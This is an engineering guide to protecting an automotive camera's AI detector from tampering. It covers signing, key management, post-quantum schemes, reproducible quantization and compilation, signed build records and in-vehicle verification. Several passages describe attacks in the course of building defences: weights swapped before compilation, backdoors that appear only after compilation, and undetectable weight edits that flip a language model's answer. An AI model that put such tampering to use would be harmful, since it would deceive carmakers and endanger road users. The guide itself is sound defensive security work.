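IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Few other developers sign their models, as the low use of Hugging Face's own signing feature shows. When OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) stated that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle showed whether an uploaded model was the one its developers had trained.

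Signatures are useful only if somebody checks them. In July 2026, after reviewing the available tools for server clusters, Kliukovkin concluded that enforcement on the download path "remains manual", but did not count how many companies check signatures. Some tools automate the check, but the one described in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, for example, checks only files that are already on the cluster, and only for the programs an administrator selects. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers. In tests of the hashing step alone, hashing large models during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

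The proposed check also has to fail closed, meaning it blocks the model if the signature is missing or the checking software crashes. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature. A warning-only setting offers no protection, but it is useful for a few weeks while a company finds its unsigned models.

CoSAI advises the producer to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and to sign it again when publishing it. Anyone who changes the model, including by quantizing it, needs to sign the result. Recipients should verify the files right after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them. For the camera, the supplier would verify the pretrained detector during intake, sign version 4.2 when training ends and check that signature before starting the compiler.

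The guidance also describes three levels of maturity. Companies begin by signing files, then link each model's signature to those of its parent models, and finally have software accept or reject models based on signed claims. The camera's supplier may be unable to complete the second level, since it can't link to a signature that the publisher never made.

### Protect the private keys

The supplier should generate its long-lived signing keys inside a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the private key. An intruder on the build server then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Sigstore's tool can use these devices through PKCS #11, a standard interface.

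Even if the signing key is kept in a hardware module, an intruder may still be able to use the module to sign something. In 2020, attackers slipped their code into SolarWinds' build process, and the company signed the result itself, which a hardware module would not have prevented. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but a leak wasn't the main problem.

**Two-person release** makes it harder to get a tampered model signed. One engineer submits the model to be deployed for signing. A second engineer, on a different computer, checks its hash against the bill of materials and the test report, and the signing module signs only after both have approved. If the second engineer reads the hash from the same compromised build server, the extra approval adds little protection. The procedure also can't catch a backdoor that neither engineer knows about.

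Development needs its own key. Engineers may sign dozens of experimental detectors a week, often through an automated process that several people can start, and two-person approval would slow them down. ECUs in test cars accept the development key, while ECUs in customers' cars accept only the production key. The carmaker has to check that finished cars reject the development key, because an engineer can easily leave it in the software by mistake.

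In 2022, a software developer installed programs on his own Hyundai's entertainment system because the private key for signing its updates came from a public programming tutorial, which anyone could find with a web search. The attack did not involve an AI model, but an ECU that relied on such a key would also accept a replaced detector.

### Who signs when both companies contribute

The carmaker is responsible for the whole car, including a detector made by a supplier. If the ECU accepts the supplier's signature alone, the supplier can release a model without the carmaker's approval. A supplier under government pressure could then change the detector in every car, and so could anyone who stole the supplier's signing key.

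If the car requires signatures from both the carmaker and the supplier, neither company can release a model alone. But if the supplier goes bankrupt in year nine and nobody can use its key, the carmaker can no longer update the camera, even to make a necessary repair.

For most projects, it is better for the carmaker to check the supplier's signature before the model reaches the car. The supplier signs the deployed model and its bill of materials with a company certificate. The carmaker verifies both, runs its own tests and signs the model with its production key, the only key the ECU accepts. The carmaker keeps the supplier's signature as evidence of what the supplier delivered. If the carmaker fine-tuned the model and the supplier only compiled it, the carmaker also signs the trained model before sending it to the supplier.

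This arrangement depends on the carmaker testing the model. If the carmaker signs models without testing them, its signature adds no protection against a dishonest supplier. The arrangement also makes the carmaker's production key the most valuable key in the process, since anyone who can use it can change the detector in all 400,000 cars.

### Keys that have to last as long as the car

An ECU needs at least one key that an attacker can't replace along with the software. Chipmakers therefore let the carmaker write a public key, or its hash, into memory that can be written only once. The code that checks the first signature at start-up is also permanent, so its signature scheme can't change.

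Suppose the carmaker chooses the key in 2027 and builds the car until 2034. If the last cars stay on the road for 15 years, the key has to resist attack for 22 years, until 2049. Anyone who breaks it before then can sign software for every car that still accepts it. Replacing the camera units in 400,000 cars, at an illustrative €200 each, would cost €80 million.

An attacker may steal the private key or compute it from the public key. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, two engineers broke it within 16 days of each other, with the help of AI coding agents. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number on idle machines, using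 open-source software that Claude had adapted to graphics processors. Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre graphics processors can now break 1024-bit keys.

A standard estimate supports the warning. For a number *N*, the work for the fastest known non-quantum method grows roughly as

*L(N)* = exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. The formula ignores smaller terms and future improvements, but it shows why 2048-bit keys are safe from this method for now, while 1024-bit keys aren't. A carmaker that put 1024-bit keys into hardware in 2010 may still have those cars on the road.

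A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, along with the elliptic-curve signatures that have replaced it in many systems. Nobody is known to have one. An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. A forged signature is useful only while a car still trusts the key, but cars will trust a key from 2027 for a very long time.

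Official advice became more urgent in December 2026. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

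#### New schemes can fail too

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures and had withstood two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. An AI model working with one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, but a carmaker that had built it into hardware early would have had no way to remove it.

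HAWK and ML-DSA, the main new signature standard, both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on problems involving the kind of structured lattice that ML-DSA uses. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not threaten ML-DSA at present. Against the smallest version of ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST says it remains confident in its standards.

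The attack's theoretical advantage grows with the size *n* of each structured component. ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more components, so its higher levels don't favour the attack in this way. Still, CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Quick replacement is hard when the key is in permanent memory.

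### Quantum-resistant signatures on an ECU

NIST (2024) released its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for signatures. The older schemes LMS and XMSS also resist quantum attacks, as far as anyone knows. Like SLH-DSA, they rely only on a hash function. The table includes a common elliptic-curve scheme for comparison.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Main drawback |
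|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | A large quantum computer would break it |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Relies on structured lattices |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | The same, with a larger safety margin |
| XMSS, 10 levels | 68 | 2,500 | Only 1,024 signatures; the signer must never reuse a one-time key |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Large signatures, slow signing |

Even the ML-DSA-87 signature adds less than 0.02% to the camera's 25 MB model. The public key needs little permanent memory, because the carmaker can store its 32-byte hash there and keep the full key in ordinary storage. The ECU does need room for the verification code and enough working memory to run it. Compact ML-DSA code already exists for the Cortex-M4, a small microcontroller core, and *Zirah* (2026) builds a signing device on it.

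*Zirah* also notes that ML-DSA can sign either the message itself or a hash of it, and that the verifier has to use the same mode as the signer. If the supplier and the ECU's programmers choose different modes, the camera will reject a genuine model, so the supplier contract should specify the mode.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) recommends hash-based schemes for firmware signing and secure boot, which checks each piece of start-up software before it runs. It also warns that ML-DSA needs protection against side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from measurements such as power use. This mainly concerns the hardware module that signs, since the car only verifies signatures and holds no private key. A stronger argument for hash-based schemes is that the model signature already depends on a hash function to fingerprint the files. If that function failed, an attacker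 might be able to swap the model whatever signature scheme the carmaker used, so a hash-based scheme adds little new risk.

The drawback of LMS and XMSS is that they are stateful. The private key is a large set of one-time keys, and the signer has to record which ones it has used. *AMORT-V1* (2026) notes that the signer must prevent both reuse of keys and rollback to an older record. If the carmaker's hardware module fails and an engineer restores last month's backup, the module may sign with the same one-time key twice, and an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge a third. Instead of relying on backups, the carmaker should divide the one-time keys among several modules in advance.

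The number of signatures also has to last. A tree of one-time keys with *k* levels allows 2*ᵏ* signatures, and with the usual settings each XMSS signature takes up

4 + 32 + 67 × 32 + *k* × 32 bytes

Ten levels allow 1,024 signatures of 2,500 bytes each, the size in the table. One release a month for 22 years would use 264 of them, but weekly releases would need 1,144. Twenty levels allow about a million signatures of 2,820 bytes each. Creating the key takes longer because the work doubles with each level, but the carmaker has to do it only once. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives 2.6 seconds on a PC for ten levels, which suggests about 45 minutes for twenty.

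SLH-DSA doesn't require this record-keeping, so a carmaker that doubts it can keep accurate records for 22 years may prefer it despite its larger signatures. Larger signatures can slow startup by giving the ECU more data to process, but that matters less than losing trust in the signing key.

OMS may not be ready for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Version 1.1.1 of the official tool, from October 2025, accepts only elliptic-curve keys from hardware modules. That is acceptable for signatures between the supplier and the carmaker, because both can install new software and re-sign old models. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) treats code signing as a separate migration case. NIST wrote the report for US federal agencies, but a carmaker can use it for planning.

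For the camera, the cautious choice is a hash-based key in permanent memory, used only to sign the start-up software. That software can contain the keys for checking models, and the carmaker can replace them in an update. The camera could use those keys to check both an ML-DSA-87 and an elliptic-curve signature on every detector. The two signatures total 4,691 bytes, and an attacker would have to break both schemes. If somebody breaks ML-DSA in 2038, the carmaker can send out start-up software that uses a different scheme, signed with the hash-based key from 2027.

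## Link the trained model to the compressed and compiled version

The supplier has now signed both trained model 4.2 and the deployed model, but neither signature shows that the deployed model came from the trained one. An intruder on the build server could give the compiler different weights, and the supplier would sign the output as usual. The supplier ran several of its backdoor tests on the trained weights, and those results apply to the model in the car only if it came from the same weights.

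### What determines the deployed model

The trained weights *W* are only one input. The deployed model *D* also depends on the quantization recipe *r*, the calibration data *C* and the build environment *E*, which includes the compiler, its settings and the target chip:

*D* = *T*(*W*, *r*, *C*, *E*)

| Input | For the camera | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained model 4.2 | Change what the detector has learned |
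| Quantization recipe | 8 bits for most layers, 16 for the last | Make some layers round more coarsely |
| Calibration data | Set 3 | Change the scales for values between layers |
| Compiler version | 8.1 | Change the instructions or the order of the arithmetic |
| Compiler settings | Permitted precisions, memory limit | Select a different implementation of a layer |
| Target chip | The camera's accelerator | Produce a file that other chips can't load |

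If the conversion *T* always gives the same bytes for the same inputs, anyone who has the inputs can repeat it and compare hashes. Software engineers call a process like this a reproducible build. In Debian, a version of Linux, over 96% of packages pass continuous reproducibility tests. Publishers of quantized models rarely provide the information needed for such a test.

### A study of 198 language-model repositories

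*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026) measures how many popular quantized models an outsider could rebuild bit for bit. The models are in GGUF, a file format for running language models on ordinary computers, and most publishers make them with the program llama.cpp. The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no weights. In each of the other 198, they searched one file's header and the model card for details of the original weights, calibration data, quantization program version and build environment.

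None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were available, under a generous rule that accepted a parent model's weights for a fine-tuned model. These repositories lacked only a record of the program and its environment. GGUF has no field for the environment, so the file headers could not have held all the required information. Publishers could have put it in the model card, but only 19 cards named the llama.cpp release, and none named the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting.

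A file can sometimes be rebuilt even when a record is missing. The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one file. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, and five on Arm processors.

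One missing setting was the exact recipe. The cards named a standard preset, but the publisher had kept some layers at a higher precision than the preset does. For one model, none of the 23 quantized versions matched when the researchers used the named preset, but all of them matched on x86 with the actual recipe, which the researchers could read from the headers of the published files.

The other was a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic. Many processors can compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. In two steps, the product 1.5129 becomes 1.51 and the answer is 0. In one step, the answer is 0.0029. When llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a block of weights and two scales are almost equally good, such a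 difference can change which one it picks, and the file then stores different numbers. By default, the compiler combined the steps on Arm but not on x86.

In a separate test of four formats, turning off the combined step made each one identical on both kinds of processor. It raised the model's prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, llama.cpp still left the combined step on by default.

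The file that failed on both processors came from an older release, which adapts its code to the machine that compiles it. None of the six configurations the researchers tried matched. The two additional failures on Arm were harmless. The hashes differed because the files stored blocks of zeros with different codes for the same value.

The researchers had used the publisher's calibration statistics. When they recomputed these from the same model and text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. The camera's supplier should therefore keep both the images in calibration set 3 and the scales it computed from them.

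#### Allowing small differences leaves room for an attacker

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* recommends making the build reproducible and then comparing the exact hashes of the rebuilt and original files, because a checker that accepts near matches can miss tampering. In its tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, honest builds on different machines varied so much that a checker allowing for the variation would also have accepted about two million small, randomly placed changes. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Tiny edits to the numbers for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the three statistical checks detected them.

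### Why a signature on the final file is not enough

If an intruder replaces the weights just before compilation, the compiled file's hash, 7be2…, still matches the one in the build server's report, so the release engineers sign the file. The trained model's signature is also valid, but it covers the original weights, which the compiler never used.

To detect the substitution, the carmaker needs evidence about the conversion, which it can get by repeating the conversion or by trusting a system that monitored it. Even a faithful conversion carries over any backdoor in the trained model that survives quantization.

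### Accelerator builds are less predictable

The rates in the study don't carry over to vehicles, because it covered only language models that llama.cpp had quantized on CPUs and left out tools that quantize on GPUs. A supplier can't assume that one compiler option will make its own builds reproducible. Suppliers still need to record the calibration data and build environment, and the chipmakers' documentation suggests that the environment matters even more for a car.

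TensorRT is NVIDIA's software for compiling and running models on its graphics processors, including those in vehicle computers. The compiler times several implementations of each layer on the chip and keeps the fastest, according to the June 2026 developer guide for DriveOS, NVIDIA's vehicle software platform (NVIDIA, 2026). If two are almost equally fast, a background task or a small change in clock speed can change which one the compiler keeps. The two implementations may add numbers in a different order or use different precisions, so repeated builds of the same model typically don't give bit-identical results.

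Once built, a compiled model is deterministic in the same environment, except in a few cases such as layers that generate random numbers. The supplier can therefore test one compiled file and expect copies of it to behave the same way on identical hardware and software, but a second build from the same weights needs its own tests.

The supplier can reduce the variation with an editable timing cache, a file that records which implementation the compiler chose for each layer so that it makes the same choices next time. NVIDIA says the cache fixes these choices, but it doesn't promise a byte-identical compiled file. Before relying on a rebuild, the supplier should compile the detector several times and compare the hashes. It also has to protect the cache, because someone who edits it could select a less precise implementation.

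By default, NVIDIA guarantees a compiled model only on the operating system, processor architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version it was built with. A compatibility mode relaxes the GPU requirement, but NVIDIA doesn't support it on DriveOS. Repeating the build therefore normally requires the vehicle's hardware. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, daniel.widmann asked whether reusing the same choices on a different GPU would give the same behaviour, and was told that small differences might remain.

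The recorded TensorRT version also needs checking. In its July 2026 release notes, NVIDIA (2026) warns that the layer-timing program reports the wrong TensorRT version on a vehicle board running QNX, an operating system common in cars. A build record that copied this number would be wrong even if its signature was valid. Also recording the hash of the installed software would avoid the problem. In a future release, the compiler for safety-related models will need a C or C++ compiler on the build machine, so the record should then include that compiler too.

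Qualcomm's vehicle chips also run models that the developer has compiled in advance. Qualcomm's *Auto Platform Overview* recommends this method and lists three target environments, each with a different set of compiler tools, so the chip's name alone doesn't identify the build. The overview doesn't guarantee that two builds will match, so a supplier would have to ask Qualcomm or test this itself.

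### Rebuild the model and compare

If the build is reproducible, a second party can detect any change to the deployed model by rebuilding it. The second party needs its own build system, because an intruder who controls a shared one can produce the same altered file twice. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, likewise calls a build "verified reproducible" only if two or more independent systems confirm it.

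For the camera, the carmaker is the obvious choice to do the rebuild. It would need the trained weights, the calibration scales, the compiler and a board with the right accelerator, but the supplier may refuse to hand over its weights. SLSA acknowledges that sharing closed source code with several rebuilders is often unacceptable and that building several independent systems in-house is probably too expensive. As a compromise, an outside laboratory could do the rebuild under a confidentiality agreement.

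A matching rebuild doesn't rule out every attack. If both parties use the same malicious compiler, they get the same malicious file. The check also can't detect a calibration set that an attacker chose to make the detector worse. If the hashes differ, the carmaker knows only that the builds differed in some way, possibly only in a timing choice.

#### How many blocks to check

The carmaker could save work by rebuilding only a random sample of the file. Suppose the supplier divides the quantized weights into 1,000 blocks and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Each random check has a 99% chance of picking an unaltered block. If the same block can come up more than once, the chance of finding at least one altered block in *k* checks is

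1 − 0.99ᵏ

For a 95% chance, the carmaker needs *k* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298, or about 300 checks. If it never picks the same block twice, 258 are enough.

Sampling is least likely to catch a small change. If the attacker has altered only one of 1,000 blocks, the carmaker needs about 3,000 checks with repeats, or 950 without, for a 95% chance of finding it. The camera's 25 million weights would fill about 98,000 blocks of 256 weights each. If 10 of those were altered, the same chance would take about 29,000 checks with repeats. A server can quantize a model of this size again with little work, so the carmaker may as well compare every block.

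The calculation also assumes that the carmaker can work out each block's exact value and that the supplier commits to the file before learning which blocks the carmaker will check. A compiler may merge layers and rearrange their weights, which makes it hard to match blocks to the trained model. Sampling is therefore more useful for the quantized weights before compilation than for the deployed model.

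### Sign a record of the build

A signed build record doesn't require a reproducible build. The build system writes down what went in and what came out, then signs the statement. In-toto, which the model-signing format also uses, provides the general structure, and SLSA specifies what a build record should contain. In the SLSA format, the main fields for the camera would be:

| Field | Meaning | Camera example |
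|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The output | Deployed model, 7be2… |
| `buildType` | The procedure | Quantize and compile a detector |
| `externalParameters` | Choices made by whoever started the build | 8-bit recipe, target chip |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files the build used | Trained model c66b…, calibration set 3, compiler 8.1 |
| `builder.id` | The build system | The supplier's production build server |

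The carmaker compares the trained model's hash in the record with the hash of the model it approved. If an intruder has substituted other weights, an uncompromised build system records the hash of those weights, and the two hashes don't match. The carmaker also has to check that the record names the expected build system and is signed with that system's key. Otherwise, it could accept a record that names the production server but was signed on an engineer's laptop.

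SLSA's *Build* track defines three levels of protection. At level 1, a record of the build exists but may be unsigned and is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build system produces and signs the record, which protects against changes after the build. Level 3 also separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps users control, so a compromised build script can't simply sign a false record. The supplier should aim for level 3 because the attack in the example happens during the build.

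Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list every dependency, so a build could meet that level even if its record omitted the timing cache or the calibration scales. The supplier contract should therefore name the inputs that the record must list. SLSA also doesn't address companies that deliberately produce malicious software. If a dishonest supplier runs the build system, the record is only the supplier's own claim. The carmaker gets stronger evidence if it runs the build system itself or pays an independent company to do so.

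Another reason for the carmaker to compile the model is that some compiled models contain executable code. *How TensorRT Works*, part of NVIDIA's general documentation, warns developers never to load a compiled model from a third party or any source they don't control from end to end. On a strict reading, the warning covers a file from a tier-1 supplier. A carmaker that can't compile the model itself should first load the supplier's file on an isolated test board.

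### Compare the models' behaviour

The supplier can also run the trained and deployed models on the same fixed set of images and compare their outputs. This works with any compiler and may reveal unintentional mistakes, such as a poor calibration set, that the other checks reproduce or record without detecting. It is hard to decide how much difference to accept, because quantization always causes some.

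Cosine similarity, a common measure for comparing the two models, treats each model's outputs as a list of numbers and equals 1 if the lists are proportional. NVIDIA reports in its release notes that some object detectors fall below a threshold of 0.95 for part of their output. Tiny numerical differences change which of several closely scored candidates the model keeps, though the most confident detections remain accurate. NVIDIA advises developers to also check the top-ranked detections or the accuracy of the whole application.

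A detector can also pass the threshold but miss a person. Suppose the trained model finds 20 objects in an image, all with the same score, and the deployed model misses one pedestrian but gives the other 19 objects the same scores. The cosine similarity is √(19/20) ≈ 0.975, which is above 0.95. The supplier should therefore also count lost objects by class, distance and lighting, and include those with low scores, because a pedestrian at night may get a low score.

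NVIDIA plans to add a reference checker that runs each compiled piece of the model on the target board and compares its results with an independent calculation on an ordinary processor. This should help find compiler errors and the layers they affect, but NVIDIA doesn't present it as a test of where the weights came from. The existing checker in NVIDIA's *NvInferConsistency.h* tests whether a file is a valid TensorRT model, so a model compiled from the wrong weights can still pass.

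Behavioural comparison is weakest against a deliberate attack. The models described earlier, whose backdoors appear only after compilation, gave the same answers before and after it on almost all ordinary images. A fixed test set makes results comparable between releases, but the carmaker should keep some images secret and replace them from time to time so that an attacker can't prepare for them.

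| Problem | Rebuild | Signed build record | Behavioural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder gives the compiler other weights | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Yes, if the build system is honest | Only if the test outputs change |
| Intruder controls the build system | Yes, if the second system is independent | No | Only if the test outputs change |
| Compiler is malicious | No, if both builders use it | No | Only if the test outputs change |
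| Calibration set is poor | No | No, but it identifies the set | Often |
| Approved weights contain an ordinary backdoor | No | No | No; both models behave the same way |

For the camera, the carmaker should require a signed build record and a behavioural comparison for every release. It can add a rebuild if repeated builds give the same hash. If they don't, the carmaker would probably spend its money better on running the build system itself than on trying to explain every mismatch.

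### The camera's build manifest

The manifest below brings the evidence together for one deployed model. The values are invented and the hashes shortened.

| Line | Recorded value | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 4.2, weights c66b… | Supplier's training team |
| Quantization recipe | Version 5, 2b90… | Supplier's deployment team |
| Calibration images | Set 3, e4c7… | Supplier's data team |
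| Calibration scales | 77a1… | Build system |
| Compiler | 8.1, installer 90d2… | Chipmaker signs the installer; build system signs that it used it |
| Settings and timing cache | d5f8… | Build system |
| Target | Accelerator and driver in camera CAM-2210-B | Build system |
| Deployed model | 4.2, build 7, 7be2… | Build system, then supplier, then carmaker |
| Behavioural comparison | Test set 12, results for both models | Carmaker's test team |
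| Rebuild | Not attempted; repeated builds gave different hashes | Carmaker |

The build system also signs all the lines up to the deployed model as a single record, so nobody can combine the calibration scales from one build with the output of another. Because its signing key is different from the one the supplier's release engineers use, an intruder who takes over the build server still can't approve a release.

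TensorRT has an option to save space by leaving most of the weights out of the compiled file, and the software adds them later on the device. A signature on the compiled file alone wouldn't cover those weights, so the manifest would have to list them separately and the carmaker would have to sign both the compiled file and the weights file.

Before the carmaker signs build 7, it checks that c66b… is the hash of the trained model it approved, that 7be2… is the hash of the file it received and tested, and that the record comes from the agreed build system. If the trained model's hash doesn't match the approved one, the carmaker rejects the build, even if every signature is valid and the detector passed its tests.

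## Verify the model in the vehicle

After the carmaker signs build 7, the detector still has to reach 400,000 cars, stay intact in their storage for years and load into the accelerator's memory at every start. An attacker or a hardware fault can change it at any of these stages, so the car needs several checks.

| Stage | What the car checks | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Update metadata | Signatures, version numbers and expiry dates | Damage to the model file itself |
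| Download | Size and hash of the file | A genuine file for different hardware |
| Installation | Hardware type and release number | Later changes in storage |
| Secure boot | Start-up software and operating system | Changed files on an unchecked partition |
| Model load | Signature, version and settings of the model | Later changes in memory |
| Driving | The hash again, or signs of altered behaviour | Changes that an attacker reverses between two checks |

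### Two repositories with separate keys

Uptane is an open standard for updating software in road vehicles. By January 2021, Automotive Grade Linux had integrated it and suppliers including Airbiquity and HERE had implemented it, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021). A carmaker that uses it has much of the update protection that UN Regulation 156 requires.

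The standard divides authority between two of the carmaker's servers, because an attacker may take over one of them. The Image repository holds every released file, along with signed metadata that gives the file's name, size and hash. People control it and rarely change it, so the carmaker can keep the repository's most important keys offline. The Director repository determines which car gets which file. It looks up each car's ECUs in a database and automatically signs instructions for that car, so its keys have to be online.

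With full verification, an ECU installs a file only if the metadata from both repositories match. An attacker who controls the Director can make the camera install only a file that the Image repository has also signed. An attacker who controls the Image repository can publish a malicious detector but can't order any car to install it. Uptane doesn't claim to withstand an attacker who controls both.

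Each repository has four signing roles with their own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Example for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | Replaces a stolen Targets key |
| Targets | Name, size and hash of each file | Deployed model 4.2, build 7, 25 MB, 7be2… |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets files | Targets version 41 |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot | Snapshot version 61 is current |

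To replace a key, the carmaker issues a new Root file. Enough holders of the old Root keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign it. If the carmaker requires at least two signatures, a thief with a single Root key can't take over.

In most cars, one ECU with an internet connection would download updates for the others. The standard calls this ECU the Primary and requires it to do full verification. The camera would be a Secondary, which may do partial verification if it lacks the computing power for full verification. An ECU that does partial verification checks only the Director's Targets file, so an attacker with the Director's key and control of the Primary could make it install anything. Uptane's *Best Practices* says that such an ECU also has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". A camera that can run a neural network can almost certainly do full verification, and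 the carmaker should require it.

### Old versions and mismatched software

If an attacker records the update that delivered detector 3.9 and replays it, with its genuine signatures, to a car with version 4.2, the camera rejects it. The camera has a record that it last accepted Targets version 41, and the replayed update contains version 38.

An attacker who controls the Director could get around this by signing a new Targets file, version 42, that tells the camera to install detector 3.9. Uptane therefore recommends giving each file a release counter, which must match in both repositories. If detector 3.9 has counter 12 and the installed detector 4.2 has counter 17, the camera rejects detector 3.9. To return to an older detector, a carmaker has to release it again with a counter of at least 17.

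In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the car the update information it already has, so the car never learns about a new version. Expiry dates help the car detect this, whereas version numbers don't, because the car receives nothing older than what it has. If the Timestamp file is valid for one day, the car can detect the attack within a day, provided its clock is right. The standard therefore requires a secure source of time. An expired file stops the car from installing updates, but its current detector keeps working.

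Genuine files can also be dangerous if they are incompatible. Suppose detector 4.2 reports pedestrians as class 2, while the old braking software treats class 2 as traffic signs. The car then has to update both the detector and the braking software, or neither. The Snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining Targets files from different releases, and the Director has to check dependencies between files when it selects what to install.

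An attacker inside the car's network could still let the camera's update through but block the one for the brakes. After each update, every ECU produces a signed report with the hash of its installed software, and the Primary sends these reports to the Director. The reports would reveal the mismatch, and they also give the carmaker its record of which car has which detector. But the car may already be driving by the time anyone reacts, so the braking software should also check the detector's interface version at start-up and ignore detections from a version it doesn't know.

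Installation should wait until conditions are safe, for instance until the car is parked, and the camera should keep a backup of the previous version in case the new one doesn't start. Uptane doesn't protect the file after installation. The standard excludes physical tampering, programming through the diagnostic port and malware inside a package the carmaker signed. Someone who can write to the camera's storage can replace the detector without using the update system.

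### Why secure boot may not cover the model

In secure boot, code in permanent memory checks the bootloader, which then checks the operating system before starting it. The operating system usually sits on a read-only partition, a section of storage that changes only during an update, so one signed hash can cover the whole partition.

A data partition holds files that change during normal use, such as logs and the camera's alignment settings. A factory signature can't cover the whole partition because its contents change with every drive. A supplier may still put the detector there to send out a new 25 MB model without replacing the operating system. Secure boot then succeeds even if somebody has replaced the detector.

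The supplier can close this gap by moving the model to the read-only partition, but then every new detector requires an update of that partition. Or it can leave the model where it is and have the operating system verify the carmaker's signature on it before each load. Secure boot has already checked the program that does this, so the chain of trust extends to the model. The signature check can use the replaceable keys in the start-up software.

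The check at load also has to cover these details:

- **Settings.** Detection thresholds and class names need the same protection as the weights, because a threshold of 0.99 can make a perfect detector miss almost everyone.
- **Version.** To reject detector 3.9 at start-up too, the camera needs a minimum version number in memory that an attacker can't reset.
- **Order.** The camera must finish the check before it interprets the file, since some compiled models contain executable code.

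The carmaker should ask the supplier which partition holds the model, which program checks it and what happens if the check fails, because a data sheet that lists "secure boot" does not establish any of this. The carmaker can test the answer by changing one byte of the model on a test camera and restarting the camera. If it still detects pedestrians with the altered file, nothing is checking the model at start-up.

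### How long the checks take

Assume that the ECU can read and hash 500 MB per second. The time for a full check is then

*t* = file size / 500 MB/s

Checking the 25 MB detector takes 0.05 seconds, which nobody would notice when starting the car. Checking a 2 GB voice-assistant model takes 4 seconds. Storage is often slower than the processor, and if it reads at 100 MB/s, the same checks would take 0.25 and 20 seconds.

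| When the car hashes the model | Detector, 25 MB | Voice assistant, 2 GB | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 0.05 s, once | 4 s, once | All later ones |
| At every start | 0.05 s | 4 s | Those after the check |
| In 8 KB blocks, on demand | 0.016 ms per block | 0.016 ms per block | Those in memory after the block's check |
| In the background, with 1% of the hashing speed | 5 s per round | 400 s per round | Those that an attacker reverses before the next round |

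Checking blocks on demand requires a hash tree. The supplier divides the detector into about 3,050 blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains, which the carmaker signs. To check a block, the ECU hashes it and combines the result with about 12 stored hashes to recompute the root. The Linux feature fs-verity checks individual files in a similar way, even on a writable partition.

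Checking each block as it is read saves a lot of time if a program reads only a small part of a large file. But a typical detector uses all its weights for every image, so the camera still has to check every block before its first detection. The main benefit here is that the ECU can hash one block while it loads the next.

For the camera, a full check at every start is simple and quick. The car can start without the voice assistant and hash its 2 GB model in the first few seconds of the drive, because safety doesn't depend on having the assistant immediately.

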